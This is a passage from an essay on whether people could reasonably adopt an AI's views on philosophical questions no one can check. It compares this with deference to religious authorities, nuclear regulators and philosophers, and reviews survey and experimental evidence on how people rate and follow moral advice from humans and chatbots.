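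Religious people often separate obedience from belief on questions of conduct. In 1968 Pope Paul VI reaffirmed the Catholic ban on artificial contraception, and a great many Catholics who accepted the Church's teaching about God neither believed nor followed this teaching. In the largest branch of Shia Islam, laypeople follow a senior scholar's rulings on matters like prayer, fasting and trade. But the scholars teach that people must reach the faith's fundamental beliefs, such as the existence of God, through their own understanding.

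An old Jewish story describes someone who obeyed a ruling without believing it was correct. Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the rabbinic court, had set the calendar using witnesses who Rabbi Joshua thought were mistaken. Gamaliel ordered Joshua to come to him with his staff and his money on the day Joshua had calculated to be the Day of Atonement, when Jewish law forbids carrying either. Joshua went because a colleague had convinced him that the court's date was binding even if the court had got it wrong.

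Scripture and tradition restrict what religious leaders can teach, and rival scholars often disagree with them in public. In many countries believers can also leave, although they may lose their family and friends if they do.

These examples show that people can adopt beliefs on authority about questions that nobody can check. The reply works only if such deference is also reasonable, which is much more controversial. Believers trust their church or their scholars because they think these authorities preserve and interpret what God has revealed. If God has revealed the answer, that is an excellent reason to trust them, but nobody offers a comparable reason for trusting AI. People who doubt the revelation will think the deference has no good basis. And since religions teach incompatible doctrines, many people who defer to them must hold false beliefs.

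### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel remains hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years. Before a country buries it, regulators have to judge whether the repository will keep it away from people for that long, and no one now alive will find out whether they were right.

Laypeople do seem to believe some of these judgments. The municipal council of Eurajoki, in Finland, had the power to refuse a nuclear waste repository but accepted it, and the Finnish parliament ratified the plan in 2001. Presumably most of the councillors believed the engineers who told them it would be safe, since they and their families would be living near it.

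This is the best precedent for the reply, because the councillors' trust looks genuine and reasonable. But it is reasonable largely because people can test many of the claims behind the safety judgment. Chemists can measure how fast metal canisters corrode. Geologists can estimate how long water has been in the rock. They can also study Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactions occurred in a uranium deposit about two billion years ago and much of the resulting waste has moved only a short distance. Specialists still disagree about how much this evidence shows. In 2018 a Swedish court advised against approving a repository until its developers had resolved doubts about the corrosion of copper canisters, although the national radiation safety regulator supported the plan. The government approved the repository in 2022. Nothing like a corrosion test can settle the dispute between Carr and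 Dunn.

Someone also has to decide how much risk it is acceptable to impose on people in the distant future, which no test can settle. For the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the US Environmental Protection Agency at first set radiation limits for only 10,000 years. A court threw out that cut-off in 2004 because it conflicted with the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, which the law required the agency to follow. In 2008 the agency kept a limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years. No measurement could show that it is fair to allow later generations almost seven times the dose. The agency had the legal authority to choose a number, but that did not persuade Nevada's leaders to accept the site. Congress overrode the state's veto in 2002, and the project later stalled.

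### Which kind of deference does the reply need?

The reply's conclusion is that people could reasonably adopt an AI's views on questions they cannot check. Obedience to courts and parliaments does little to support that conclusion, because people have good reasons to obey that are unrelated to accuracy. Disputes have to end, both sides have had a hearing, and the losers can try again later. Someone who thinks the Supreme Court gets moral questions right only half the time can still have good reason to obey it.

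People sometimes go beyond obedience and change their own minds. Sloman and colleagues told volunteers how a panel of ordinary citizens had changed its mind after studying a policy for three days, without telling them anything new about the policy. In the first of five studies, about a hundred people considered a proposal to give every newborn American a savings account. After they learned that support on the panel had fallen from 43% to 13%, their own support fell from 70% to 47%. Opinions on foreign aid barely moved. Because the same people answered twice, some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, but the later studies that compared separate groups also found shifts on some policies.

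So people are willing to take some of their political opinions from others. But the volunteers had reason to trust the panel, because its members were people like themselves who had studied balanced evidence and questioned competing experts. They may not trust philosophers in the same way. Whether a savings account for every child is a good idea also depends partly on what it would cost and achieve, which people can eventually find out.

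### Is compliance enough?

A defender of AI can answer that belief hardly matters in practice. Adelstein wants AI to make high-stakes decisions, and a decision can take effect without convincing everyone. The company's managers need to know whether to switch the program off, and their staff can carry out the instruction whatever they think about consciousness. Someone has to decide, because leaving the program running is also a choice. Warnock's committee similarly had to choose between allowing some research and allowing none.

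This answer makes the defender's task easier. To justify giving an AI decision authority, the defender would only have to show that it makes better decisions than the people who would otherwise make them, not that each of its answers deserves belief. But this still requires some evidence that the AI is more often right about uncheckable questions, and the precedents provide none. The defender could instead appeal to fairness and say that people should obey an AI for the reasons they obey a court. The AI's intelligence would then be irrelevant, and its authority would depend on a fixed remit, published reasons, a right to appeal its decisions and some way to remove the AI.

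A legislature could provide all of these. It could ask an AI for advice, as the British government asked Warnock, and keep the final decision for itself. However, the 561 MPs who voted in 1990 were supposed to judge for themselves whether an early embryo deserved protection. If legislators approved a recommendation because it came from the AI, they would be relying on the AI's judgment about the uncheckable question, and would need a reason to think that judgment reliable.

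Compliance is also safer when people can reverse the decision. Parliament can change the fourteen-day limit, but the managers cannot restore a program they have destroyed. Even when a decision is reversible, people may stop wanting to reverse it. Warnock thought that the six years between her report and the law had helped the public get used to embryo research, and Sloman and colleagues cite evidence that people take some of their moral judgments from lawmakers. People who began by merely obeying an AI might come to assume that its decisions were correct. Washington's voters were able to legalise assisted suicide because many people kept opposing the ban after the Supreme Court upheld it.

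## How much do people defer to philosophers, and how much to AI?

If people already defer to philosophers, a defender of AI can say that deferring to an AI about philosophy would be nothing new. Someone who defers to philosophers about capital punishment has some idea what philosophers think of it and shares their view because philosophers hold it. Researchers can therefore investigate deference by measuring whether the public knows what philosophers think, whether it agrees with them, and whether people change their minds when they learn what others think.

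### What the public knows

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes summaries of what climate scientists agree on, and journalists report them. Ethics has nothing similar. Someone who has read Peter Singer knows that one famous philosopher objects to eating meat, but would be wrong to assume that most philosophers do.

The best evidence of what philosophers think comes from two surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Alongside the first, in 2009, PhilPapers invited people to predict the results. Of the 727 who did, 648 were philosophers or graduate students in philosophy, so we can learn little about the public from their guesses. The guesses were poor, and David Bourget and David Chalmers, the philosophers who ran the survey, concluded that philosophers are often wrong about how common various views are in their own profession. People outside the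 profession are unlikely to know better.

If so, few people can be deferring to philosophers as a group, and most who disagree with them aren't refusing to defer either. People may have picked up some ideas that began with philosophers, perhaps from teachers, judges or novelists, but someone who doesn't know where an idea came from isn't adopting it because philosophers hold it.

### Whether the public agrees

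In 2020, PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take its second survey, and 1,785 completed it. Its *Survey Results* can be compared with recent American polls. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults. Gallup asks Americans every May which kinds of behaviour they find morally acceptable, and its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* gives the answers for 2026. *Most Americans Believe in God, but Many Rarely Attend Church* (2026) summarises a large Pew study from 2023–24.

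| Question | Philosophers, 2020 | US public |
|---|---|---|
| God | 67% atheism, 19% theism | 83% believe in God or a universal spirit, 16% do not |
| Capital punishment | 75% impermissible, 18% permissible | Pew: 68% morally justified for a crime like murder, 28% morally wrong. Gallup: 52% morally acceptable |
| Eating animals | 48% say eating meat is permissible, 26% only products such as milk and eggs, 18% neither | No matching question. Gallup: 57% find buying fur clothing acceptable |

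The philosophers' figures include people who only lean towards a view, and a few people who chose more than one answer.

On the first two questions the gaps are very large, although the wording explains some of the difference. Philosophers might not count someone who believes in a universal spirit as a theist. But 54% of Americans told Pew they believed with absolute certainty, nearly three times the share of philosophers who even lean towards theism.

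Polling methods can make a large difference to the figures for capital punishment. Pew's question mentioned murder, while PhilPapers asked only whether capital punishment is permissible. Between 2019 and 2020, Pew asked Americans about the death penalty both online and by phone, and support was 9 to 13 points higher online. This may explain much of the difference between Pew's 68% and Gallup's 52%. The two organisations also report different trends. Oliphant and Cerda report that support for the death penalty has risen by six points since 2021, whereas *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Bedard, 2026) cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which support was at its lowest since 1972. On either organisation's figures, Americans are about three or four times as likely as philosophers to find the death penalty acceptable.

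Views on eating animals are harder to compare, because the 20 kinds of behaviour in Gallup's poll do not include eating meat. People's diets are some guide to their views. In 2023, 4% of Americans told Gallup that they were vegetarian and another 1% that they were vegan, while between 40% and 45% of the philosophers thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. But people do not always live by their moral opinions, and some of the philosophers who think eating meat is wrong presumably still eat it. Almost half of philosophers think eating meat is permissible, so a layperson who wanted to defer to the profession would not know which view to follow.

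The managers wondering whether their conversational program is conscious would have the same problem. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 33% of philosophers favoured functionalism, which is roughly Dunn's view that the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness. Another 22% favoured dualism, which treats the mind as something over and above the physical, and 13% identified conscious states with brain states. On AI systems of the time, 3% thought that some were conscious and 82% thought that none were. On future systems, 39% thought that some would be conscious, 27% thought that none would, and the rest took neither side. The managers' program is one of those future systems, so they would find no majority to defer to.

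### Why disagreement is not refusal

Most people have probably never heard the philosophers' opinion, so even a large, real gap does not show that they considered it and rejected it. The gap might also have existed before the philosophers studied philosophy, since the people who choose that career are not typical. Pew found that 71% of Americans with no more than a high school education favour the death penalty, compared with 52% of those with a postgraduate degree and 36% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree. Most academic philosophers have a doctorate, and American academics tend to be on the left, so philosophers would probably oppose the death penalty more than the public does even if they had learned nothing relevant from philosophy.

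This explanation probably covers only part of the gap. Democrats with a postgraduate degree are still twice as likely as philosophers to support the death penalty. Some of the remaining difference may be because some philosophers live in countries that abolished it long ago. Studying the arguments may also lead philosophers to oppose it, or the kind of person who enjoys such arguments may be more likely to oppose it anyway. The surveys can't separate these causes. Fewer than a quarter of the invited philosophers answered, and those who did may differ from the rest.

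Agreement with philosophers would not prove that people defer to them either. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. About 63% of philosophers would divert it and 13% would not. Laypeople often say they would divert it too, but they usually answer as soon as they hear the story, and hardly any of them can be relying on what philosophers have said about it.

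### Whether people move when told

An experiment can measure deference more directly, because researchers control what people learn about others' opinions. To test deference to philosophers, they could tell one group that 75% of philosophers think capital punishment is wrong, tell another that 75% of ordinary people think so, tell a third nothing, and compare how much each group's views changed. None of the experiments below did this, but each gives some evidence about what would happen.

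*Rethinking the moral–conventional divide* (Kimbrough and Thrasher, 2025) reports two studies in which 731 people read short stories about an action that either fitted or violated the local consensus. They consistently judged the action more acceptable when the people around approved of it, even if it was harmful. Many psychologists and philosophers have supposed that moral judgments do not depend on what other people think. On their view, a child will accept eating with fingers at a school where everybody does it, but will still think hitting is wrong at a school where everybody approves of it. The effect of consensus was larger when the story took place in the distant past or future or in an alien setting. An authority's endorsement of the action made almost no difference.

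People responded to the crowd and hardly at all to the authority, but this doesn't necessarily show that they won't defer to moral experts, because an authority in a story need not be an expert on ethics. The participants may not have been deferring to the crowd, either. If everyone in a village thinks it fine to walk into a neighbour's kitchen without knocking, someone can call this acceptable there but rude at home without necessarily taking the villagers' word about morality. The villagers' approval changes the situation itself, because nobody minds the visits.

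Economists are a better test of whether people give experts extra weight. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020), 204 Americans first rated two statements on a five-point scale: that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and that a gold standard would improve prices and employment for the average American. They then saw the opinions of 100 people of varying politics, who all agreed with the first statement and disagreed with the second. Half the participants believed these people were professional economists, and the other half believed they were members of the public. Everyone then rated the statements again.

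People moved towards the consensus, but they moved no further when it was the economists' than when it was the public's. About 55% said they trusted economists' opinions on economic policy, and 67% said Congress should rely on them, so low regard for economists does not explain the result. People who expressed more trust also moved no further than those who expressed less. The result matches what Johnston and Ballard found in 2016.

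The experiment may understate how much economists influence people in ordinary life. A hundred members of the public with different politics would almost never agree unanimously about trade with China, so their agreement would be striking evidence, and a participant might reasonably take it as seriously as agreement among economists. The researchers could also have missed a small difference, because each group had about a hundred people.

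Meyers and colleagues suspected that people overestimate their own knowledge and so see little need for experts. In later studies, they asked participants to write a step-by-step explanation of how something works before hearing from anyone else. People who try this usually discover that they understand much less than they thought, and in these studies they then changed their views more in response to economists than to the public. This happened even when the explanation was unrelated to the economic question. If people also overestimate their grasp of ethics, some humility might make them more willing to listen to philosophers. But economists know facts about trade that most people don't, and it is much less clear what ethicists know that would settle whether the death penalty is wrong.

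Meyers and colleagues also describe Zagzebski's observation that people tend to treat experts as authorities on how to do things but not on which things to do. For example, people might rely on an economist to say how to trade efficiently with another country but decide for themselves whether to trade with it. Capital punishment and eating meat are questions about what to do, so people may be less willing to leave them to experts, however well informed the experts are.

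### A professor and a nine-year-old

The closest experiment to a direct test with philosophers comes from a University of Lisbon master's thesis, *The Good Child, the Virtuous Professor and Me* (Amaral, 2020). Amaral noted that psychologists had seldom studied how other people's verdicts affect moral judgments. The 159 participants first judged three dilemmas on their own. For six more, Amaral paired each participant with one of two fictional advisers, either Carlos, a 41-year-old philosophy professor, or Diogo, a nine-year-old schoolboy. In one of these dilemmas, a flood will drown ten villagers unless an engineer closes a floodgate, which will send the water towards a house with two people in it. Participants saw whether their adviser strongly approved or strongly disapproved of closing the gate, said how far they agreed, and then gave their own answer on a nine-point scale.

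Participants agreed somewhat more with the professor than with the child, by 5.99 to 5.24. Their own answers also followed the professor's more closely. People whose professor approved of sacrificing the few gave answers that averaged 6.48, against 5.48 for people whose professor disapproved. For the child, the difference was about a quarter of a point. The advisers gave no reasons for their verdicts on these dilemmas, so the professor's arguments could not have persuaded anyone. Some participants seem to have given a little weight to the mere fact that the professor held a view, which is close to deference.

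This is weak evidence, though. The averages mix answers people gave before and after they met the adviser. Amaral reports a similar pattern in the later answers alone, but the difference between how much people changed with the professor and with the child was not statistically significant. The study also had no group without an adviser. People who had at first opposed sacrificing the few became more favourable to it even when the professor was against it, so something other than deference also affected their answers, perhaps the new dilemmas themselves.

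The adviser's recommendation mattered far more than the adviser's identity. People's agreement averaged 7.29 when the adviser favoured saving the larger group and 3.98 when the adviser opposed it. A professor also differs from a nine-year-old in many ways besides knowing philosophy, so a 41-year-old plumber might have been just as influential as the professor.

The experiments suggest that people adjust their opinions to other people's, as Sloman and colleagues' volunteers did when they learned how a citizens' panel had voted. But there is little sign that people adjust much more to experts, at least on questions about what ought to be done. So a defender of AI cannot assume that the public already defers to philosophers as it does to surgeons. The experiments don't show whether people are right to give philosophers so little weight.

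### Rating an AI's advice

Researchers have studied how people respond to moral advice from AI much more directly than how they respond to advice from human philosophers. Their experiments measure several things that news reports tend to treat as the same. People may rate an AI's advice highly without doing what it recommends. They may also follow the advice without deferring to the AI, either because its reasons convinced them or because they had already decided to do the same thing.

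Most of the well-known results concern ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) gave 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. GPT-4, which then powered the best version of ChatGPT, wrote one passage in each pair. A student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other, and the researchers chose the best student answers from a group of 68. They did not tell participants that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed.

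Participants preferred GPT-4's passages on most measures, including how intelligent, fair and trustworthy the writer seemed, and agreed with them more. The researchers scored each person from −10 (always preferring GPT-4) to +10 (always preferring the student). The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for agreement and −1 for trustworthiness. Over all ten measures it was −1.4, so the typical participant leaned only modestly towards GPT-4. But most participants leaned that way, and the effect was large by the usual statistical standard (r = 0.64). GPT-4 and the students did not differ reliably in how compassionate or biased they seemed.

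One passage explained why it is wrong to rob someone at gunpoint. Others dealt with hitting a boy and shooting a dog, and half the pairs were about breaches of custom, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Most readers would have believed armed robbery was wrong long before they took part, so their agreement with GPT-4 is not deference.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style rather than better moral reasoning. Aharoni and colleagues' results make this plausible. After they revealed that a chatbot had written half the passages, about 80% of the participants correctly identified its passages more than half the time, and 70% mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer than the students'. Aharoni and colleagues had warned that style and content may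 be hard to separate, because readers use word choice to judge what a passage means.

Later researchers compared AI with a professional, a more demanding standard than first-year students. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a weekly New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues asked 900 people recruited online to evaluate Appiah's advice and advice from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. The participants rated the AI's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that people who read a dilemma quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about long and earnestly. He saw no reason to consider their average impression more reliable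 than Appiah's judgment.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly met this objection by including experts in ethics. Their pilot study used 20 dilemmas from Appiah's column, judged by 17 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, 69 business students, and 100 people recruited online. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could imitate his style. When participants rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale without knowing who wrote them, the AI's advice scored an average of 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When they saw both answers and had to choose the more useful one, they picked the AI's 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to establish a real preference.

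So an AI from 2023 could write advice that most people found about as useful as a distinguished philosopher's, and more recent models are far more capable. Dai's worry about merely apparent progress and Adelstein's prediction that AI will become good at philosophy would both lead us to expect these ratings, and we can't tell from the ratings which of the two is right, because no one can check the answers.

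### Distrust of AI advisers

People are much less enthusiastic when they know the adviser is an AI. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to consider asking an AI for moral advice. The average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. The second group read both pieces of advice, labeled by author, and judged the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and judged the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

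The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the researchers also changed the question, as they acknowledge. The first group said whom they would want to hear from, and the second said which piece of advice was more useful. Someone might want to take a painful family problem to a person and still find the AI's answer more practical, so the rise may not mean that people lose most of their distrust once they see what an AI can do. The effect of the labels is easier to interpret, because the second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice. Knowing the source lowered the share who found the AI's advice more useful by about seven percentage points and, on the seven-point scale, moved the comparison by about 0.4 points in Appiah's favour.

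That is a small advantage for a human expert with Appiah's credentials, and it doesn't show whether people were favouring the philosopher or penalising the AI. The AI also fared worse when it was vague. On four of the 20 dilemmas, people favoured the AI less after reading its advice than the first group had without reading it. These dilemmas tended to be less emotional, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear, and Appiah had given a clear instruction while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

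Another experiment seems to show a stronger prejudice against AI. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two older OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family. About 150 other people then said whether they agreed with each answer and guessed whether a human or a machine had written it. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. On the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, they agreed more with the AI's answers than with the human ones. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had.

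The researchers describe this as a bias against AI. But the participants decided for themselves which answers came from a machine, so some may have attributed an answer to AI because they found it cold or wrong-headed. Meincke and colleagues attached the labels themselves, which rules this out, and the penalty they found was small.

### Following and deferring

What people say about AI advisers is a poor guide to how much the advisers influence them. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported an experiment on ChatGPT's advice about trolley problems. ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants' judgments shifted towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. Aharoni and colleagues cite research in which advice had a similar influence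 whether people believed it came from a language model or from a human moral adviser.

ChatGPT gave different people different advice, so this experiment shows that they followed the advice and did not just happen to agree with it. But they may have been convinced by ChatGPT's arguments rather than deferring to it. In 2025 the same researchers compared advice given with and without reasons. People followed advice without reasons about as readily, and this was also true when they thought a human adviser had given it. The researchers suggested that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the participants were deferring, but they would have deferred to almost anyone.

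If that is right, these results do little to support the case for trusting AI. Unlike a patient who trusts a doctor, someone who takes the nearest verdict to escape a hard choice has not judged the adviser to be reliable. The habit could also have odd effects when many people share it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm a few people to save many, from one version to the next. People who followed the chatbot would have received different guidance after the update, although no one had discovered anything new about ethics.

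People's answers to trolley problems are also unusually easy to change, because the problems are imaginary, the participants have nothing at stake, and many people feel torn. People might be much harder to sway on the death penalty or the existence of God, where they have long-standing convictions and friends who share them. Meincke and colleagues used more realistic problems, but measured which advice people preferred, not what they did afterwards.

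Garcia and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, early adopters already use chatbots to inform personal decisions, and a substantial share of people seem willing to delegate moral decisions to AI. But counting the people who ask an AI for advice would not show how many defer to it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move an ailing parent into a care home, reads its answer, and then moves the parent. The answer may have raised a consideration they had missed or reassured them about a decision they had already made, or they may have acted because the chatbot said to. To tell which, we would need to know what they would have done if the chatbot had recommended keeping the parent at home. Krügel and colleagues could answer that kind of question by giving different people opposite advice, but a person who consults a chatbot in daily life usually sees only one answer.

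## Are people right not to defer to philosophers?

People seem to give philosophers' opinions little extra weight, at least on questions about what they ought to do. If that is a mistake, a defender of AI can answer the dilemma about which human experts an AI resembles. The defender can say that people ought to defer to good philosophers, and so also to an AI that is at least as good at philosophy.

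Some critics of deference doubt that philosophers are reliable. Others accept that some philosophers may be reliable but doubt that outsiders can tell which. Still others think there is something wrong with taking moral conclusions on trust, even from a source that is always right. An AI might avoid one of these objections but not the others.

### Do philosophers judge moral cases better?

Moral philosophers often test theories against imagined cases. If a theory implies that a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, most people count that against the theory. The method is reliable only if people's judgments about the cases are reliable. In the early 2000s researchers began to find that laypeople's judgments depend on details that should not matter, such as which of two cases they read first. Many philosophers replied that professionals would do better,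 since training improves people's judgment in fields like law and mathematics.

In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this. They gave philosophers and other academics pairs of moral cases and varied the order. Some pairs described identical bad conduct, such as drunk driving, that killed someone in one case and did no harm in the other. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

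Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gave philosophers a better chance to show their expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, and used some of the most famous cases in the field. They also asked half the participants to think about how they would respond to different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

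Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar in a version of the trolley problem. One was to divert the boxcar, and the other was to push or drop a person into its path. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated diverting it 3.2 on average if they saw that case first, and 4.2 if they had just judged the other one. The order affected philosophers no less than other people. Of the philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two acts the same rating when the diversion came first, and 56% did so when it came second. Among other philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%. There is no sign here that specialising helps, though with just 99 specialists, this is not good evidence that they are worse than their colleagues.

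In the second test, participants read about a disease that would kill 800 people unless someone acted, or about a similar nuclear accident, and chose between two programmes. One was certain to save 200 people. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. When the description gave the number of people each programme would save, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When it gave the number who would die, which is equivalent, 79% did. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Some philosophers said they were experts on this effect and already had a stable opinion about it. Of these, 42% chose the gamble in the first version and 86% in the second, though there were only 47 of them.

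Both programmes save 200 people on average, so perhaps either choice is acceptable. But if only one is right, the philosophers did about as well as they would have by tossing a coin, whichever one it is. Averaged over the two wordings, about 56% of them chose the gamble.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people whose answers change with the wording may be reasoning well. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be, which makes the safe programme more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second story people read. But the gap nearly vanished there, with 60% choosing the gamble in one version and 56% in the other.

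The results cast less doubt on philosophers' views about general principles. One such principle, the doctrine of double effect, holds that using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. In 2012, philosophers' support for the doctrine was 46% or 62%, depending on the order of the cases. In the larger experiment, it was 59% or 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

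A layperson who deferred to philosophers would also usually want the views they had reached after years of arguing with colleagues, on capital punishment for example, rather than a quick verdict on a trolley problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments did not test such considered views, though many of those views rest partly on judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known work on the trolley problem, would have changed her mind because of the order in which she saw the cases.

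### A small advantage for ethicists

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann described a large online study whose results were slightly more favourable to ethicists. They wrote five scenarios, each designed to trigger a well-known bias, and gave moral philosophers and laypeople one of two versions. In one scenario, Carl stands on a pier while a shark swims towards five people. He can draw it away by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman who is swimming in between. One version asked whether Carl should make the noises and save the five swimmers, and the other whether he should make the noises and kill the fisherman.

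Across the five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect looked larger among laypeople, but the difference could have been chance. When Horvath and Wiegmann analyzed each scenario separately, they found a clear effect on philosophers only in a version of the disease problem, and on laypeople in both that problem and the shark story. They concluded that ethicists have a genuine advantage in some cases, but that nobody could predict which ones without running the experiment.

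Even this may be too generous, because finding an effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. The second result may have narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. Schwitzgebel asked whether the researchers had corrected for testing several biases at once, which makes a fluke more likely. Wiegmann answered that they had not and that the shark result would not be significant after the correction, though he would still bet on it holding up in a new study.

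The study also gives some reason to be careful about the case against philosophers. Earlier researchers had reported that both philosophers and laypeople judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann also tested for this bias and didn't find it in either group.

None of these experiments found a gap like the one between a chess master and a beginner. This is not very surprising, because an ethicist never finds out about misjudging the shark case, whereas chess players tend to lose after misjudging a position and can learn from it.

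### Would laypeople do any better?

Great philosophers have also made terrible moral mistakes. In *Should You Defer to Ethical Experts?*, Schwitzgebel (2019) discusses Sarah McGrath's doubt that supposed experts on ethics really are experts. He mentions Aristotle's defence of slavery, Kant's opinions about wives, servants and homosexuality, and philosophers' support for the First World War. Disagreement among philosophers is another reason to doubt their expertise. No theory of consciousness has majority support among them, so if the theories conflict, most philosophers must be wrong about consciousness.

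However, a layperson who refuses to defer still has to rely on someone's judgment, usually their own. Many Greeks accepted slavery without relying on Aristotle, and the order of the trolley cases swayed the academics outside philosophy just as easily. If philosophers and laypeople are equally unreliable, laypeople have no reason to prefer their own opinions, though they may not have much reason to adopt the philosophers' opinions either. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, a paper in The Philosophical Quarterly, argues that people are commonly suspicious of moral deference because it resembles deferring to an equal, someone no more likely to be right than they are.

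Philosophers could also be better than other people at reasoning without being better at judging cases. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, cites research by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez in which studying philosophy predicted stronger reasoning skills. He thinks biases like those in the trolley experiments affect people's moral judgments more than their ability to see what follows from what. That would make philosophers worth consulting. But good reasoning leads to true conclusions only when it starts from true premises, and on most moral questions philosophers disagree about the premises.

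### Finding the reliable ones

Not every philosopher shared the prejudices of the time. In about 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay, which he never published, arguing that the law should not punish sex between men. Kant condemned such acts. Someone in 1800 who wanted to defer to the best moral philosopher in Europe would have had excellent reasons to choose Kant, given his enormous reputation. Most people now agree with Bentham because they have changed their minds about homosexuality, not because they found a better way to rank philosophers.

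Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Users could score its past answers only if they already knew which were right, which is the problem Goldman found with track records.

Howell does not think this problem is decisive. A user might check the app on moral questions they can answer and then trust it on harder ones, if success on the easy ones carries over. They might also take someone else's word that the app is reliable, as most people do with scientists. We also do not usually insist on proof that a source is reliable before we believe it. If we did, we would need proof that the proof was reliable, and so on without end. When we ask a stranger for directions, for example, we only avoid people who look obviously unreliable.

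This last point is a good reply to anyone who demands proof of reliability in every case. But a person given bad directions soon finds that the station is not there, which is partly why strangers rarely lie about where it is. And a chain of people vouching for a scientist ends with someone who has seen the results, as Hardwig required, while a chain vouching for a moral philosopher may not.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, argues from ordinary life that people can find good moral advisers. Children defer to their parents because the parents have learned more about right and wrong, and it would be very strange if this difference disappeared when the child turned eighteen. Most adults know someone wiser than they are about some part of morality, such as how to be generous without making the other person feel awkward. Sreenivasan also thinks it is easier to judge one virtue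 reliably than to judge what is right all things considered, which requires weighing every virtue against the others.

Deferring to a friend about generosity seems reasonable, partly because people see some of the results. If a friend's advice keeps leaving your guests embarrassed, you will stop asking for it. The case for deferring is much weaker on the questions philosophers argue about, such as whether an early embryo matters morally. A friend's skill with guests is little evidence of good judgment on that question, and you won't see a similar result that shows their advice was bad.

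### Why philosophers don't trust one another

Philosophers presumably know best how good philosophers are at their work, yet they rarely take one another's word for the answer to a major question. Lewis Ross finds this puzzling in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026). Philosophers now divide up their work much as scientists do, and publish thousands of papers on very narrow questions. This would make sense if they used one another's results to answer the big questions, but they treat those results with suspicion, and most of the papers seem to add to the disagreement. Many philosophers may therefore be spending their careers on work that settles nothing.

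Some philosophers explain the distrust by denying that philosophy aims at truth. Lewis Ross considers a less drastic explanation, which is that philosophers disagree so much. If you simply adopt one philosopher's answer about what makes actions right, your choice is arbitrary, because another would have given you a different answer.

He argues that trust is reasonable among philosophers who already share a framework. If two researchers agree that policies should aim to improve everyone's welfare, counting each person equally, one can rely on the other's analysis of a health programme without redoing it. An expert on voting theory can likewise trust another's proof about what follows from axioms they both accept. Groups like these can make progress even while the profession is divided, and one of them might have found the answer to a big question. But since the groups contradict one another,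 most of them are probably wrong, and their members cannot easily tell whether their own group is right.

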